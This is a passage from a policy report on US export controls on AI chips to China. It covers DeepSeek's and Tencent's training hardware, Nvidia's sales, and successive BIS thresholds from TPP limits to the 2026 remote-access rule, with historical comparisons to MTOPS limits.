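Nvidia had slowed the H800's NVLink connections, which join the chips within a server. Zhao and colleagues explain that DeepSeek compensated by giving each server eight fast network cards for InfiniBand, the network between servers. Its engineers also changed the software and the model:

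- They wrote a schedule called DualPipe, under which a chip computes on one batch of data while it sends or receives another.
- They let each token go to at most four servers. A chip sends the data over InfiniBand once per server, and a chip there passes it to the right experts over NVLink.
- They sent the outgoing data as 8-bit numbers, which halved that traffic compared with 16-bit numbers.
- They set aside 20 of each chip's 132 processor groups to move data.
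- They saved enough memory to avoid tensor parallelism, a way of splitting each layer of the model across chips that needs heavy traffic within a server.

DeepSeek's figures suggest that NVLink wasn't the main bottleneck in moving tokens between experts, even after Nvidia had cut its bandwidth by more than half. NVLink delivered 160 gigabytes per second in one direction, 3.2 times InfiniBand's 50. In the time InfiniBand took to bring a token to a server, NVLink could pass it to an average of 3.2 experts there. V3 uses eight experts per token, or two per server if they are spread evenly over four servers. DeepSeek calculated that it could have used as many as 13 without increasing communication time.

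The 2022 limit had slowed NVLink, which connects the chips inside each server, but a large cluster also depends on the links between servers. Nvidia's standard H100 servers use eight InfiniBand cards of the same speed as DeepSeek's, so DeepSeek was at no disadvantage there. With faster NVLink, however, DeepSeek might have found tensor parallelism worthwhile, and its engineers would have had less to work around.

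### What V3 shows about the 2022 limit

*Rethinking LLM Advancement* compares V3 with Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, which performed about as well or worse. Llama needed 30.84 million GPU-hours on H100s, 11 times as many as V3 needed on chips with slower links. Nearly all of the difference in GPU-hours comes from the design of the models. Zhao and colleagues estimate that Llama needs 2,448 billion operations per token, almost ten times as many as V3, and Meta trained it on slightly more tokens.

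The H100 and H800 did similar amounts of work per second. Meta reported training on 15.6 trillion tokens, which implies about 340 trillion operations per second on each H100, compared with 386 trillion on each H800. This supports BIS's 2023 conclusion that the H800 was nearly comparable to the H100 for training. The H800's higher figure doesn't mean it was the better chip, because DeepSeek had the advantage of doing most of its arithmetic with 8-bit numbers.

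V3 is much weaker evidence against the 2023 rule. BIS had restricted the H800 more than a year before DeepSeek released the model. DeepSeek could have bought all 2,048 chips legally in 2023, and a new export rule doesn't remove chips a buyer already has.

A limit on computing speed would have made the same training run more expensive. If BIS had applied its 4,800 limit without the link condition in 2022, DeepSeek would have needed about 6,800 legal chips, or about 13,700 H20s, to finish in the same time. Both estimates assume the chips reach the same fraction of their peak speed. The H20 might do somewhat better, since its links are fast for its computing speed. A large company could afford either cluster, and could buy it legally because BIS limits the TPP of each chip, not the total a customer can buy.

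DeepSeek also had older hardware. Its parent company, the hedge fund High-Flyer, had built a cluster of about 10,000 A100s, which DeepSeek's engineers described in a 2024 paper. V3's low training cost therefore doesn't show what a laboratory could achieve if it had only ever had 2,048 H800s.

DeepSeek also runs V3 for its users on H800s. *Serving Large Language Models on Huawei CloudMatrix384* (2025) describes groups of 144 chips for decode, in which each chip generates an average of 1,850 tokens per second across all users. Link speed matters more here. Zhao and colleagues calculate that communication over InfiniBand would limit each user to about 67 tokens per second. On an Nvidia system that joins 72 newer chips with much faster links, the limit would be about 1,200. Both are theoretical best cases, but they show that the links, rather than memory, can be the bottleneck in decode when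 a model is spread across many servers. BIS stopped limiting link speed in 2023.

### Tencent and the H20

*Whack-a-Chip*, by Gupta and colleagues, was an early attempt to find out from public documents which chips Chinese companies were using. They studied Hunyuan-Large, a mixture-of-experts model that Tencent released in November 2024. According to the description accompanying the model's code, Tencent trained it on H20s.

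Gupta and colleagues also tested how much they could learn from the code alone, by ruling out chips step by step:

1. The training scripts use a communication library that works only with Nvidia chips, which rules out AMD.
2. They use a 16-bit number format that Nvidia introduced with the A100's generation, which rules out older chips.
3. They let chips in different servers exchange data directly, a feature that Nvidia reserves for data-center chips, which rules out gaming cards.

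The remaining candidates include the A100, A800, H100, H800 and H20, and the code doesn't show which one was used, so the evidence that Tencent used H20s is Tencent's own statement. The company had little reason to invent it, though a company that had used smuggled chips might prefer to name a legal one.

Gupta and colleagues don't report how many H20s Tencent used, but we can estimate the number roughly. Training takes about six operations per active weight for each token. Hunyuan-Large has 52 billion active weights, and Tencent reported training it on 7 trillion tokens, so training took about 2.2 trillion trillion operations. About 7,000 H20s could do that in two months if each reached 40 percent of its 16-bit peak. So Tencent's statement is believable, and the H20 is usable for training.

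The evidence that Tencent evaded the controls is weaker. Gupta and colleagues found that Tencent had reported using A100s for an image model in May 2024. But Tencent could legally buy A100s until the late summer of 2022, and the researchers list stockpiling as one way Chinese companies obtained chips. They also found a paper on generating video games that reports experiments on eight H100s, enough to fill one server. The same team had worked with Tencent on an earlier version of the paper, but this version didn't mention the company. This is a reason to ask where the H100s came from, but it doesn't establish that Tencent smuggled them.

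Gupta and colleagues argue that hardware-centered controls are futile because better software lets developers train leading models on weaker chips, and because BIS will always be responding to the next chip just under the limit. They suggest that the government identify harmful uses of AI, set benchmarks for them, and train its own models on restricted hardware to learn what China could achieve.

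Their evidence supports the weaker conclusion that limits on individual chips can't stop a rich company from training a good model. *Rethinking LLM Advancement* draws roughly this conclusion from V3. The controls would be futile only if they also had no useful effect on cost, speed or scale, and one model trained on an unknown number of chips can't show that.

The argument about software also has a problem. Aarne and Petrie (2025), in *Part III* of a study of security mechanisms built into AI chips, point out that more efficient algorithms usually help developers with many chips as well as those with few. American companies can use mixtures of experts and shorter numbers too. Better software will eventually defeat controls meant to keep China below a fixed level of capability, but it doesn't necessarily reduce the American lead, which National Security Adviser Jake Sullivan said in September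 2022 should be as large as possible.

### Sales of the A800, H800 and H20

Nvidia doesn't usually publish sales figures for individual chips, so the total for the A800 and H800 is uncertain. In August 2023 the Financial Times reported that four Chinese internet companies had ordered $5 billion of Nvidia chips, including about 100,000 A800s for delivery that year. Nvidia told investors in November 2023 that 20 to 25 percent of its recent data-center revenue came from selling newly restricted products to China and other affected countries. Its data-center revenue for the three quarters to October was about $29 billion, so those sales would be about $6 billion to $7 billion. That is an upper estimate for the A800 and H800, because it includes other chips and other countries.

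The H20 sold in much larger numbers. SemiAnalysis estimated that Nvidia sold about a million in 2024. The Financial Times reported a price of $12,000 to $13,000 per chip, so those sales would have brought in at least $12 billion. This is consistent with the $17.1 billion of revenue that Nvidia reported from all products in China, including Hong Kong, in the year to January 2025.

A million H20s have about the same total TPP as 150,000 H100s and about the same total memory bandwidth as 1.2 million H100s. BIS had greatly reduced the computing power of each legal chip, but Chinese companies bought enough of them to obtain a large total capacity, especially for decode.

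In April 2025 the US government told Nvidia that it needed a license to sell the H20 to China. Nvidia had already sold $4.6 billion worth that quarter and could not ship another $2.5 billion worth. It recorded a $4.5 billion charge for unsold stock and supplies it had agreed to buy. Few customers elsewhere wanted such a slow chip, though Nvidia later sold about $650 million worth to a customer outside China. A company that designs a chip just below a legal limit therefore risks losing most of its investment if the government changes the rule.

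| Period | Chips | Reported or estimated sales |
|---|---|---|
| February to October 2023 | A800, H800 and other newly restricted products | At most $6 billion to $7 billion, including some countries other than China |
| 2024 | H20 | About 1 million chips |
| February to April 2025 | H20 | $4.6 billion |
| August to October 2025 | H20 | About $50 million |
| August to October 2026 | H200 and other licensed chips of its generation | $2.4 billion |

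### The H200 and Beijing's import limits

In 2026 the US government licensed sales of the far more powerful H200, but the Chinese government held them back. The US approved ten Chinese buyers, including Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance, according to AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026). In July, *US licenses widen Nvidia H200 access in China, but shipments remain minimal* (Li, 2026) described deliveries as negligible.

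In August, ByteDance and Tencent each received about 10,000 H200s, according to a Financial Times report summarized in Deccan Chronicle's *Nvidia H200 Chips Reach China in Small Shipments* (2026). The US had cleared each company to buy up to 100,000, but Beijing wanted them to keep the chips outside mainland China to support domestic chipmakers. China was issuing import licenses case by case (James, 2026, *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses*), much as the US was doing with export licenses.

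By early November, about 600,000 H200s were in storage in Hong Kong, according to two people quoted in AsiaOne's *Nvidia chips pile up in Hong Kong as China withholds import approval* (2026). Those chips have as much combined TPP as four million H20s. On 17 November, Nvidia's interim chief executive, Colette Kress, told investors that the company had sold $2.4 billion worth of licensed chips to China in the quarter to 25 October. She said that Nvidia had stopped shipping them and had no current plans to resume, but gave no reason. The two figures evidently don't cover the same chips, since $2.4 billion for 600,000 H200s would be only $4,000 each.

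The $2.4 billion was about 2 percent of the $107.6 billion in data-center revenue that Nvidia reported for the quarter. Beijing was restricting imports at the same time, so the small share doesn't show how strict the US rules were. Even these limited deliveries were substantial by DeepSeek's standards. A company with 10,000 H200s has almost five times as many chips as DeepSeek used to train V3, and each H200 has the same TPP as the H800s that DeepSeek used.

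### Legal workarounds and smuggling

Aarne and Petrie view the 2023 rule more favorably than Gupta and colleagues do. They write that the new definition "appears to have successfully covered the relevant chips" and that widespread smuggling then replaced legal workarounds. On this view, smuggling is partly a sign that BIS restricted the right chips, since few buyers would take the risk if they could legally buy something as good.

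The Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, estimated that smugglers brought between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips into China in 2024, with a median estimate of 140,000.

If those 140,000 chips were all H100s, they would have about the same combined TPP as the million H20s Nvidia sold legally that year, but the H20s would have more than eight times the combined memory bandwidth. So smuggling replaced only part of the legal trade. Aarne and Petrie are right that no company could legally sell China another chip like the H800 after 2023, but their claim that the definition covered the relevant chips holds only if "relevant" means the best chips for training. For decode, the H20 was at least as relevant as the H100 in many uses, and Nvidia could sell it there without a license until April 2025.

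### What China would have built without the controls

None of these figures shows how many chips Chinese companies would have bought, or what models they would have trained, if BIS had never restricted exports. If China had still supplied 20 to 25 percent of Nvidia's data-center revenue in the quarter to October 2026, sales there would have been $22 billion to $27 billion instead of $2.4 billion. But that share might have fallen anyway as Huawei and other Chinese chipmakers improved, or risen if Chinese companies had expanded as fast as American ones. The controls also gave Beijing a strong reason to favor domestic chips, so they may have indirectly caused part of the later drop in Nvidia's sales.

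When chips are scarce, Nvidia can sell other customers the ones it doesn't send to China. The controls may therefore have left more chips for American companies, which would widen the US lead without showing up in Nvidia's total revenue.

A shortage of good chips may have pushed DeepSeek's engineers to make their models more efficient. But a design that needs a tenth of the operations per token saves any company money, so DeepSeek might have adopted it even with unlimited access to H100s. It could then have used the extra chips to train a larger model or run more experiments. Comparing DeepSeek with a similar Chinese laboratory that faced no controls would help show how much the shortage mattered, but no such laboratory exists.

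*Rethinking LLM Advancement* quotes DeepSeek's chief executive as saying that money had never been the company's problem and that "bans on shipments of advanced chips are the problem." This is the closest thing to direct testimony, and it is good evidence that the controls constrained DeepSeek, but it doesn't show how much more the company would have achieved without them.

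## What regulators measured next: rules from 2024 to November 2026

Since 2023, BIS has kept the TPP and performance density limits in 3A090 and added other measurements. Some cover features that TPP doesn't measure, such as memory. Others add up TPP across many chips, because a limit on each chip doesn't stop a buyer from getting more computing power by buying more chips.

| Measure and date | Threshold | Gap | Status in December 2026 |
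|---|---|---|---|
| Memory bandwidth density, December 2024 | More than 2 GB/s per mm² | Chinese chipmakers could buy fast memory for their own AI chips | In force |
| Transistor count, January 2025 | 30 billion, with later increases for some chips | Factories depended on what customers told them | In force, and stricter since November 2026 |
| Aggregate TPP of companies and countries, January 2025 | Various | 3A090 limits each chip, not the total a customer buys | Never enforced, now rescinded |
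| Memory and interconnect bandwidth, April 2025 | The H20's figures | The H20 was slow only by TPP | Imposed by a letter that BIS has not published |
| TPP and total memory bandwidth, January 2026 | Under 21,000 and under 6,500 GB/s | Published limits on processors ignored memory | In force |
| Aggregate TPP of a data center's Chinese customers, November 2026 | More than 12 million | Chinese companies could rent chips they could not buy | In force, with comments open until 19 January 2027 |

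### Fast memory sold on its own

Until December 2024, a Chinese company could buy stacks of high-bandwidth memory and package them with a processor of its own design. That month, BIS (2024) added controls on this memory, which it called "important for advanced computing". The controls had a good chance of working because two South Korean companies and one American company make nearly all of it.

BIS measures the memory by its bandwidth density, the bandwidth in gigabytes per second divided by the area of the stack or package in square millimetres. PolicyRisk's *Chip Export Rules Get Nerdy Licensing Tweak* gives the limit as 2. The H200's six stacks deliver 4,800 gigabytes per second, or 800 each. Each stack covers roughly 110 mm², so its density is about 7. An ordinary memory chip on a gaming card might deliver 64 gigabytes per second from a 168 mm² package, a density of about 0.4.

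The limit therefore falls in a wide gap between two kinds of product, whereas the 2022 limits were right next to the A100. Adding area, which got the H20 under the performance density limit, is much less practical here. A manufacturer would need a package of at least 400 mm² to bring one of the H200's stacks down to 2.

BIS does not apply the limit to memory packaged with a processor if the package's main function is processing. It classifies the whole package by TPP and performance density instead. Without this exclusion, nearly every data-center chip with high-bandwidth memory would need a license because of its memory, including chips that BIS had chosen not to control in 2023. But the exclusion also let Chinese companies that could not buy bare stacks import H20s, each with 96 gigabytes of the same kind of memory.

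The exclusion gave suppliers a reason to attach a processor to memory just for shipping. SemiAnalysis reported in April 2025 that one supply chain had packaged memory stacks with a cheap logic die, using weak solder so that the buyer could remove the memory. Such a package would only nominally meet the description of a processor.

### Counting transistors at the factory

In October 2024, the analysis firm TechInsights found a die made by TSMC inside a Huawei AI processor, although Huawei had been on the Entity List since 2019. TSMC had apparently made the die for a different Chinese customer. Reuters reported in November that the Commerce Department had ordered TSMC by letter to stop shipping certain advanced AI chips to customers in China.

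In January 2025, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) turned this into a general rule. BIS said the rule responded to requests for clearer procedures and would help factories and packaging companies. A factory that makes an advanced logic chip must now presume that the chip falls under 3A090.a and that its designer intends it for data centers. The factory can overcome the presumption if BIS has approved or authorized the designer. For other designers, the factory or an approved packaging company can overcome it by confirming that the finished package has fewer than 30 billion transistors. For packages without high-bandwidth memory, the limit rises to 35 billion in 2027 and 40 billion in 2029.

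BIS lets companies estimate the transistor count by multiplying die area by the transistor density of the manufacturing process. A factory knows both numbers without asking the customer. The H100 has about 80 billion transistors on 814 mm², or 98 million per square millimetre. At that density, a die of about 305 mm² has 30 billion transistors.

The transistor limit reverses the incentive in the performance density rule, which favors large dies. When the factory counts transistors, a larger die brings the chip closer to the limit, and one as large as the H20's would have nearly three times the permitted number. This doesn't affect Nvidia, because it is a trusted designer, but it does affect a little-known company ordering a very large die.

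Transistor count is a crude guide to AI performance. Apple's M3 Max, a laptop processor, has 92 billion transistors. A crude measure matters less in a presumption than in a ban, because a designer of harmless chips can apply for approval, but it still creates paperwork. PolicyRisk reports that BIS expected 375 more license applications a year and 1,704 more submissions under two license exceptions. A month later, BIS (2025) made another fix to the 3A090 entry, correcting its table of license requirements.

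In November 2026, BIS removed some of the ways to overcome the presumption. According to Morrison Foerster, the remaining options for a designer without approved or authorized status depend on where the designer or its ultimate parent company is based.

### Adding up chips: the AI Diffusion Rule

BIS published its *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025) on 15 January 2025, five days before the Biden administration left office. The rule revised the agency's chip controls and added a control on the weights of some advanced AI models. It extended the license requirement to the whole world, with exceptions for close allies and small orders, and set quotas for most other countries.

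BIS expressed the quotas in aggregate TPP. The instructions, which CustomsMobile reproduces, tell exporters to add up the TPP of every chip in the order. A thousand H100s, at 15,832 each, come to 15.8 million. Converted into H100s, the main quantities were:

- 3.2 million, or about 200 H100s. JD Supra explains that an exporter using the rule's exception for small orders had to notify BIS before a shipment this large.
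- 26.9 million a year, or about 1,700 H100s, for everything a company ordered under the exception for small orders.
- 790 million, or about 50,000 H100s, for most countries outside the close allies from 2025 to 2027.
- About 5.1 billion, or 320,000 H100s, over two years for a data-center company with special approval in one country. A Census Bureau notice, *NEW BIS LICENSE TYPES C76*, confirms that such companies were subject to cumulative allocations.

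The largest cloud companies faced a percentage limit instead. Under the text BIS published, an approved company from the United States or a close ally could keep no more than 25 percent of its AI computing power outside the United States and its close allies.

Adding up TPP across chips addresses a weakness that performance density had only reduced, because splitting a chip into smaller ones doesn't change the total. However, BIS counted only chips that met the parameters of 3A090.a when it calculated the 25 percent share, so a company's H20s and similar chips counted as zero. A quota set in TPP also covers fewer chips as chips improve. A country's quota of 790 million TPP would have covered 50,000 H100s but only about 14,000 B300s.

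The Semiconductor Industry Association (SIA), the US chipmakers' trade group, objected that BIS had applied the quotas far too broadly, to mainstream products "regardless of use case or cluster size" and to older chips already in use around the world (SIA, 2025). SIA's members stood to lose sales, and the exception for small orders addresses part of the complaint. But SIA is right about cluster size. Fifty data centers with 1,000 H100s each use up the same quota as one with 50,000, although only the large site is suited to training a very large model.

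In May 2025, two days before most companies had to comply, BIS announced that it would not enforce the rule, but it left the text in place for another 18 months. In August 2026 the regulations still had instructions for countries "subject to a per-country TPP allocation". Morrison Foerster says it was unclear which parts remained valid, since some had restated earlier guidance.

On 31 May 2026, BIS confirmed that exporters need a license to sell advanced chips to any company with a Chinese ultimate parent, wherever the buyer is located. Tech Times' *BIS Closed China AI Chip Loophole* (2026) reported that Chinese companies might have been able to buy Nvidia's newest chips without licenses for up to 18 months, though Trump administration officials disputed that this had ever been possible. In November 2026, BIS rescinded most of the AI Diffusion Rule but kept the worldwide reach of its foreign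 direct product rule for advanced chips.

### The H20 letter and payments to the government

In April 2025, the US government told Nvidia it needed a license to export the H20 to China. According to Nvidia's filing, the requirement also covered any other chip that reached the H20's "memory bandwidth, interconnect bandwidth, or combination thereof". AMD said its China-specific chip, the MI308, needed a license too.

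The letter is the clearest evidence of what officials thought TPP had missed. They restricted the H20 by the two features that Nvidia had left alone or improved, and did not mention the one it had cut. BIS was again using interconnect bandwidth as a criterion, 18 months after dropping it. The word "combination" also kept Nvidia from repeating what it did in 2022, when it escaped a two-part test by lowering one of the numbers.

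The government gave a narrower reason, that Chinese buyers might use the chips in a supercomputer. It did not publish the letter, so other designers could not tell how far below the H20's memory bandwidth of 4,000 gigabytes per second they had to stay. A company could find out by asking, as AMD had in 2024.

The restriction lasted about three months in its original form. In July 2025, Nvidia announced that the government had promised to grant licenses. In August, the Financial Times reported that Nvidia and AMD had agreed to pay the government 15 percent of their revenue from H20 and MI308 sales in China. Later that month, Nvidia told investors that officials expected 15 percent or more but had not published a regulation requiring it. In December, President Trump said that Nvidia could sell the much more powerful H200 to approved Chinese customers and that the government would take 25 percent.

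These payments don't change a chip's TPP, but they led to a new use for the metrics. In January 2026, Trump imposed a 25 percent tariff on certain advanced chips entering the United States. The proclamation described the chips by two sets of ranges: a TPP between 14,000 and 17,500 with memory bandwidth between 4,500 and 5,000 gigabytes per second (GB/s), or a TPP between 20,800 and 21,100 with memory bandwidth between 5,800 and 6,200 GB/s. The H200 fits the first set and AMD's MI325X fits the second.

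### January 2026: from a ban to a test of eligibility

The day after the proclamation, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) replaced the presumption of denial with case-by-case review for applications to sell chips to China if the chips have a TPP under 21,000 and total memory bandwidth under 6,500 gigabytes per second. It gave the H200 and MI325X as examples of such chips.

| Chip | TPP | Share of the TPP limit | Memory bandwidth (GB/s) | Share of the bandwidth limit |
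|---|---|---|---|---|
| H20 | 2,368 | 11% | 4,000 | 62% |
| H200 | 15,832 | 75% | 4,800 | 74% |
| MI325X | About 20,900 | 99.6% | 6,000 | 92% |
| B300 | 56,000 | 267% | 7,700 | 118% |

The MI325X's TPP is calculated from AMD's figure of about 2,615 teraFLOPS for dense 8-bit arithmetic. BIS seems to have set a limit based on an existing product, as it did with the A100 in 2022, but this time the product falls just under the limit.

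BIS put the new thresholds in a different part of the regulations, where they affect how officials review license applications. A data-center chip with a TPP of 4,800 or more still falls under 3A090.a and still needs a license for China, but the review now depends on the 21,000 threshold. A chip with a TPP of 10,000 gets case-by-case review, while one with a TPP of 22,000 still faces a presumption of denial, so applying is likely to be worthwhile only below the threshold.

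The new test uses memory bandwidth instead of performance density as its second measure, alongside TPP. A chip has to be under both limits, so a designer can't offset high memory bandwidth with a low TPP. The H200's performance density is about 19, more than three times the 5.92 at which the strictest controls can begin, but this doesn't affect whether it passes the new test.

BIS also made it much less useful to design a chip specially for China. An applicant must show that the aggregate TPP of its exports of a product to China and Macau will be no more than half that of its shipments of the same product to US customers. A company that has shipped 400,000 units to US customers, for example, can export 200,000. The H20 is far below both limits, but Nvidia made it for China, so it would have little or no allowance under this condition. The allowance counts all US shipments since the product's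 launch, which favors older chips that US customers bought in large numbers.

The applicant must certify that the exports won't delay American orders or take up factory capacity needed for them. It must explain any change in the chip's specifications since launch, list remote users from China and several other countries, and confirm that the chips are not for military use. An independent American laboratory must also test a sample from every shipment in the United States and confirm the chip's TPP, memory bandwidth, interconnect bandwidth and memory capacity. BIS had previously relied on the manufacturer's advertised specifications. Because the testing takes place in the United States, chips made in Taiwan must pass through US customs, where the government can collect the 25 percent tariff.

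Chips shipped to China from any other country and chips for Chinese companies' subsidiaries abroad still face a presumption of denial. An H200 for Alibaba in Hangzhou may therefore get a more favorable review than one for Alibaba in Singapore.

Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, said in a statement that "export controls should evolve with changes in technology". That explains the addition of memory bandwidth better than it explains the number 21,000. By January 2026 the B300 had 3.5 times the H200's TPP, and a government that wanted to keep a fixed lead could relax its limits as its own chips improved. But officials had said in 2022 that they wanted "as large of a lead as possible", which would have meant leaving the limits where they were. *BIS Relaxes Export License Review for H200 Chips to China and Macau*, by the law firm ArentFox Schiff, warns that the certifications create legal risk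 for exporters.

### November 2026: renting instead of buying

A Chinese company that could not import a chip could still use one in Malaysia over the internet. In 2009, BIS issued an opinion that providing computing power through the cloud was not subject to its regulations, and it repeated that view in 2014, according to the law firm Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026).

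The rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 closes much of this gap. An exporter needs a license to send advanced chips to a data center anywhere in the world if it knows the data center will provide "significant" computing power to companies with headquarters or an ultimate parent in China, Macau or another country under a US arms embargo. Wiley and Morrison Foerster both report that "significant" means more than 12 million in aggregate TPP. The requirement also applies if a data center starts serving such customers after receiving its chips. Officials will review applications case by case.

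The rule's license requirement applies to the chips, and remote access is the use that triggers it. AIAIAI.FYI's *SemiAnalysis* (2026) is misleading when it says that BIS now treats remote access as an export, because Wiley explains that the agency has only narrowed its old position. The relevant location under the rule is the customer's headquarters, so Johnson (2026), in *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad*, is also misleading in describing the data centers as being in embargoed countries.

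The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) writes "SI", for "super intelligence", where earlier rules used "AI". It explains in a footnote that it is following an executive order on terminology. The new name doesn't change which chips the rule covers.

Dividing 12 million by a chip's TPP gives the number that a data center can offer to Chinese customers without a license.

| Chip | TPP | Largest number within 12 million |
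|---|---|---|
| H200 | 15,832 | 757 |
| B300 | 56,000 | 214 |
| Rubin | 140,000 | 85 |

Nvidia sells its newer chips in racks of 72, so three racks of B300s would slightly exceed the threshold. DeepSeek's 2,048 H800s had an aggregate TPP of 32.4 million, nearly three times the threshold. US officials had cleared ByteDance and Tencent to buy up to 100,000 H200s each, an aggregate TPP of about 1.6 billion per company.

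The threshold limits how much computing power a customer can use at once, but not for how long. DeepSeek-V3 took 2.788 million GPU-hours to train on H800s, over about two months. The same work would take about five months on 757 rented H200s, which have the same computing speed as H800s. It would take about eight months on 214 B300s at 8 bits, because their TPP reflects their faster 4-bit mode. A Chinese company could therefore train a model like V3 on rented chips without crossing the threshold, but could not train one 20 times larger in a reasonable time.

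A customer might also rent from several data centers. BIS counts "linked data centers" together, which Morrison Foerster describes as facilities networked to share resources, balance workloads and replicate data as one. Ten unconnected providers could therefore apparently supply 757 H200s each. Training one model across them would be slow, but running a finished model would be easy, since each site could answer different users' questions. The workaround resembles cutting a large chip into small ones. The threshold's effect also depends on whether a data center adds up all its Chinese customers or counts each one separately. Morrison Foerster expects the threshold and the method of aggregation to be major subjects of public comment.

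When BIS adds up TPP across chips, the total still does not measure memory. The rule covers chips and computers under 3A090 and 4A090. The H20 falls outside both, so a data center could probably offer Chinese customers any number of H20s for decode without triggering this control.

BIS exempts commercial recommender systems, the programs that choose which products an online shop displays or which video a social media app plays next, reasoning that they do not pose the same threat to national security. The exemption spares companies like ByteDance, whose apps serve hundreds of millions of people outside China. But the same chips can run a recommender or train a language model, so their specifications don't show which use a customer intends. EconoTimes' *China Warns of Countermeasures Over U.S. Data-Center Chip Rule* (2026) reports that the exemption requires exclusive use for recommenders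 and regular reporting. Officials will therefore have to check how customers use the chips, which BIS tried to avoid in 2022 by controlling hardware.

The rule also requires licenses for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where BIS sees a high risk of diversion. Companies with US headquarters are exempt if they file reports. *No Red Flags* (Nanos, Patel and Sherman, 2026) offers evidence of diversion through Southeast Asia. China records importing 75 times as much server value from Taiwan as Taiwan records exporting to China. Much of that gap could have an innocent explanation, because China records where goods were made, Taiwan records where it shipped them, and the figures include ordinary servers. But the servers passing through Malaysia and Indonesia average $350,000 to $450,000 each, which suggests they are AI servers.

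### Early effects and criticism

Data centers already serving Chinese customers above the threshold have until 17 February 2027 to get a license, but some owners are not waiting. *US moves to ‘close off indirect access’ as Nvidia B300s hit resale* (Stan, 2026) reports that within a week of the rule taking effect, sellers were offering thousands of B300s, which two people familiar with the market said had been meant for data centers renting to Chinese companies. SemiAnalysis estimates that $12.58 billion of cloud business has been delayed or cancelled, according to AIAIAI.FYI. This is good evidence that the rule affects the market, but it is too early to say how much computing power Chinese companies have lost.

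BIS (2026) said in its announcement that the Treasury Department and the National Security Council had written the rule, which immediately drew criticism. In *US curbs China’s remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* (Stan, 2026), a fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations said, "I have never seen a BIS rule that was not written by BIS." BIS employs the specialists who answer exporters' questions about how to calculate TPP, though the threshold isn't wrong just because others wrote it.

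Morrison Foerster argues that BIS makes "contestable assertions" about the legality of earlier arrangements under which Chinese companies used foreign data centers. These assertions give operators that relied on the 2009 and 2014 opinions reason to worry. Nanos and colleagues point out that Chinese companies can still legally build data centers in the United States and use them from abroad, a gap that exists because the chips never leave the country.

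On 17 November, China's Commerce Ministry warned of unspecified countermeasures, EconoTimes reported, and a Foreign Ministry spokesperson said that China would "do what is necessary" to protect its rights. According to AIAIAI.FYI, SemiAnalysis predicts that Chinese laboratories may train models at home and run them in foreign data centers. The threshold would encourage this because training a model requires many chips in one place and running one does not.

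### Bills in Congress

BIS can change its limits without a vote in Congress, as it did in January 2026. Several members of Congress have tried to take away that power by writing TPP into law. The GAIN AI Act would have made chipmakers offer advanced chips to American customers before selling them to China, and called for denying licenses for chips with a TPP of 4,800 or more. The Senate included it in its version of the annual defense bill in October 2025, but Congress left it out of the final law that December. A month later, BIS adopted a similar requirement that exporters certify that American customers would not have to wait for chips.

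The AI OVERWATCH Act, which the House Foreign Affairs Committee approved in January 2026, would let Congress block individual chip sales to China, much as it can block arms sales. The bill also uses technical thresholds to define the chips it covers. Thresholds in a statute would be harder for an administration to relax, but also harder to update when Nvidia releases a new chip or designs one to stay under them.

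On 4 December 2026, Nanos and colleagues listed two other bills as pending. The Remote Access Security Act, which the House passed in January, would give BIS explicit authority over remote access, which the agency currently has to regulate through its controls on chip exports. The MATCH Act concerns chipmaking equipment. Any bill that Congress has not passed when its session ends in early January 2027 will lapse, and its supporters would have to reintroduce it.

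## How other legal thresholds fared, and what could replace a fixed limit

### Computer exports before AI

In November 1997, Congress passed a law requiring exporters to notify the Commerce Department before selling certain countries a computer rated above 2,000 MTOPS (millions of theoretical operations per second). The provision, reproduced in *50 U.S.C. Chapter 56*, allowed for other thresholds, which Presidents Clinton and Bush needed because ordinary computers kept reaching the limits.

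MTOPS was the unit of composite theoretical performance (CTP), a predecessor of TPP that exporters also calculated from specifications. In 2006, BIS replaced CTP with adjusted peak performance, measured in weighted teraflops (WT). The table lists the main levels above which exporting a computer to countries such as China and Russia required a license.

| Date | Limit |
|---|---|
| January 1996 | 7,000 MTOPS for civilian buyers, 2,000 for military ones |
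| Just before August 2000 | 20,000 MTOPS for civilian buyers |
| August 2000 | 28,000 MTOPS for all buyers |
| Just before January 2002 | 85,000 MTOPS |
| January 2002 | 190,000 MTOPS |
| April 2006 | 0.75 WT |
| 2011 | 1.5 WT |
| 2016 | 12.5 WT |

The limit for civilian buyers rose 27-fold in the six years to January 2002, doubling about every 15 months. Nvidia's data-center chips have doubled their 16-bit speed slightly more slowly, every 17 months.

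The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, reported in *Export Controls* (2000) that officials settled on a limit of 28,000 MTOPS because the industry expected to be selling eight-processor machines of 26,000 MTOPS by early 2001. The law required the President to report on every military use of computers up to the new level. An earlier government-sponsored study had identified 172 such uses, 47 of them on machines between 20,000 and 28,000 MTOPS, the range the change freed. The President's report discussed 22 uses and did not assess what any of them would mean for national security.

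GAO made this complaint repeatedly. In its testimony *Export Controls*, it told Congress that the executive branch had not clearly stated which security interests each performance level protected. GAO's *Export Controls* (2002) called for a more thorough analysis of the increase to 190,000 MTOPS, and its *President's Justification of the High Performance Computer Control Threshold* (2006) found that the case for the new WT limit also did not fully meet the law's requirements.

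The measure itself was also failing. By 1999, engineers had linked readily available computers into clusters that reached about 70,000 MTOPS, two and a half times the limit that the President set a year later. One of the clusters GAO pictured was in India, a country subject to the stricter limits. GAO concluded that the controls were ineffective because they covered one machine at a time. The Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory confirmed that such clusters existed. But officials at Los Alamos, another weapons laboratory, told GAO that clusters were harder to operate than to build, because staff had to do by hand much of what a supercomputer vendor's software did automatically. So the limit could still have slowed a foreign weapons program, even if it couldn't stop one.

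Government and industry experts told GAO that MTOPS was "an outdated and invalid means" of deciding which machines to control. The score depended heavily on a processor's clock speed and left out memory access time and the connections between processors. The performance of delivered systems already differed by a factor of two from what their scores implied.

### Weighted teraflops

GAO later reported that Commerce's technical advisers had convened a panel to replace CTP. The result was the formula in the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of New Formula for Calculating Computer Performance* (2006). The United States had agreed on the formula with its partners in the Wassenaar Arrangement, a group of 40 countries that coordinate export controls.

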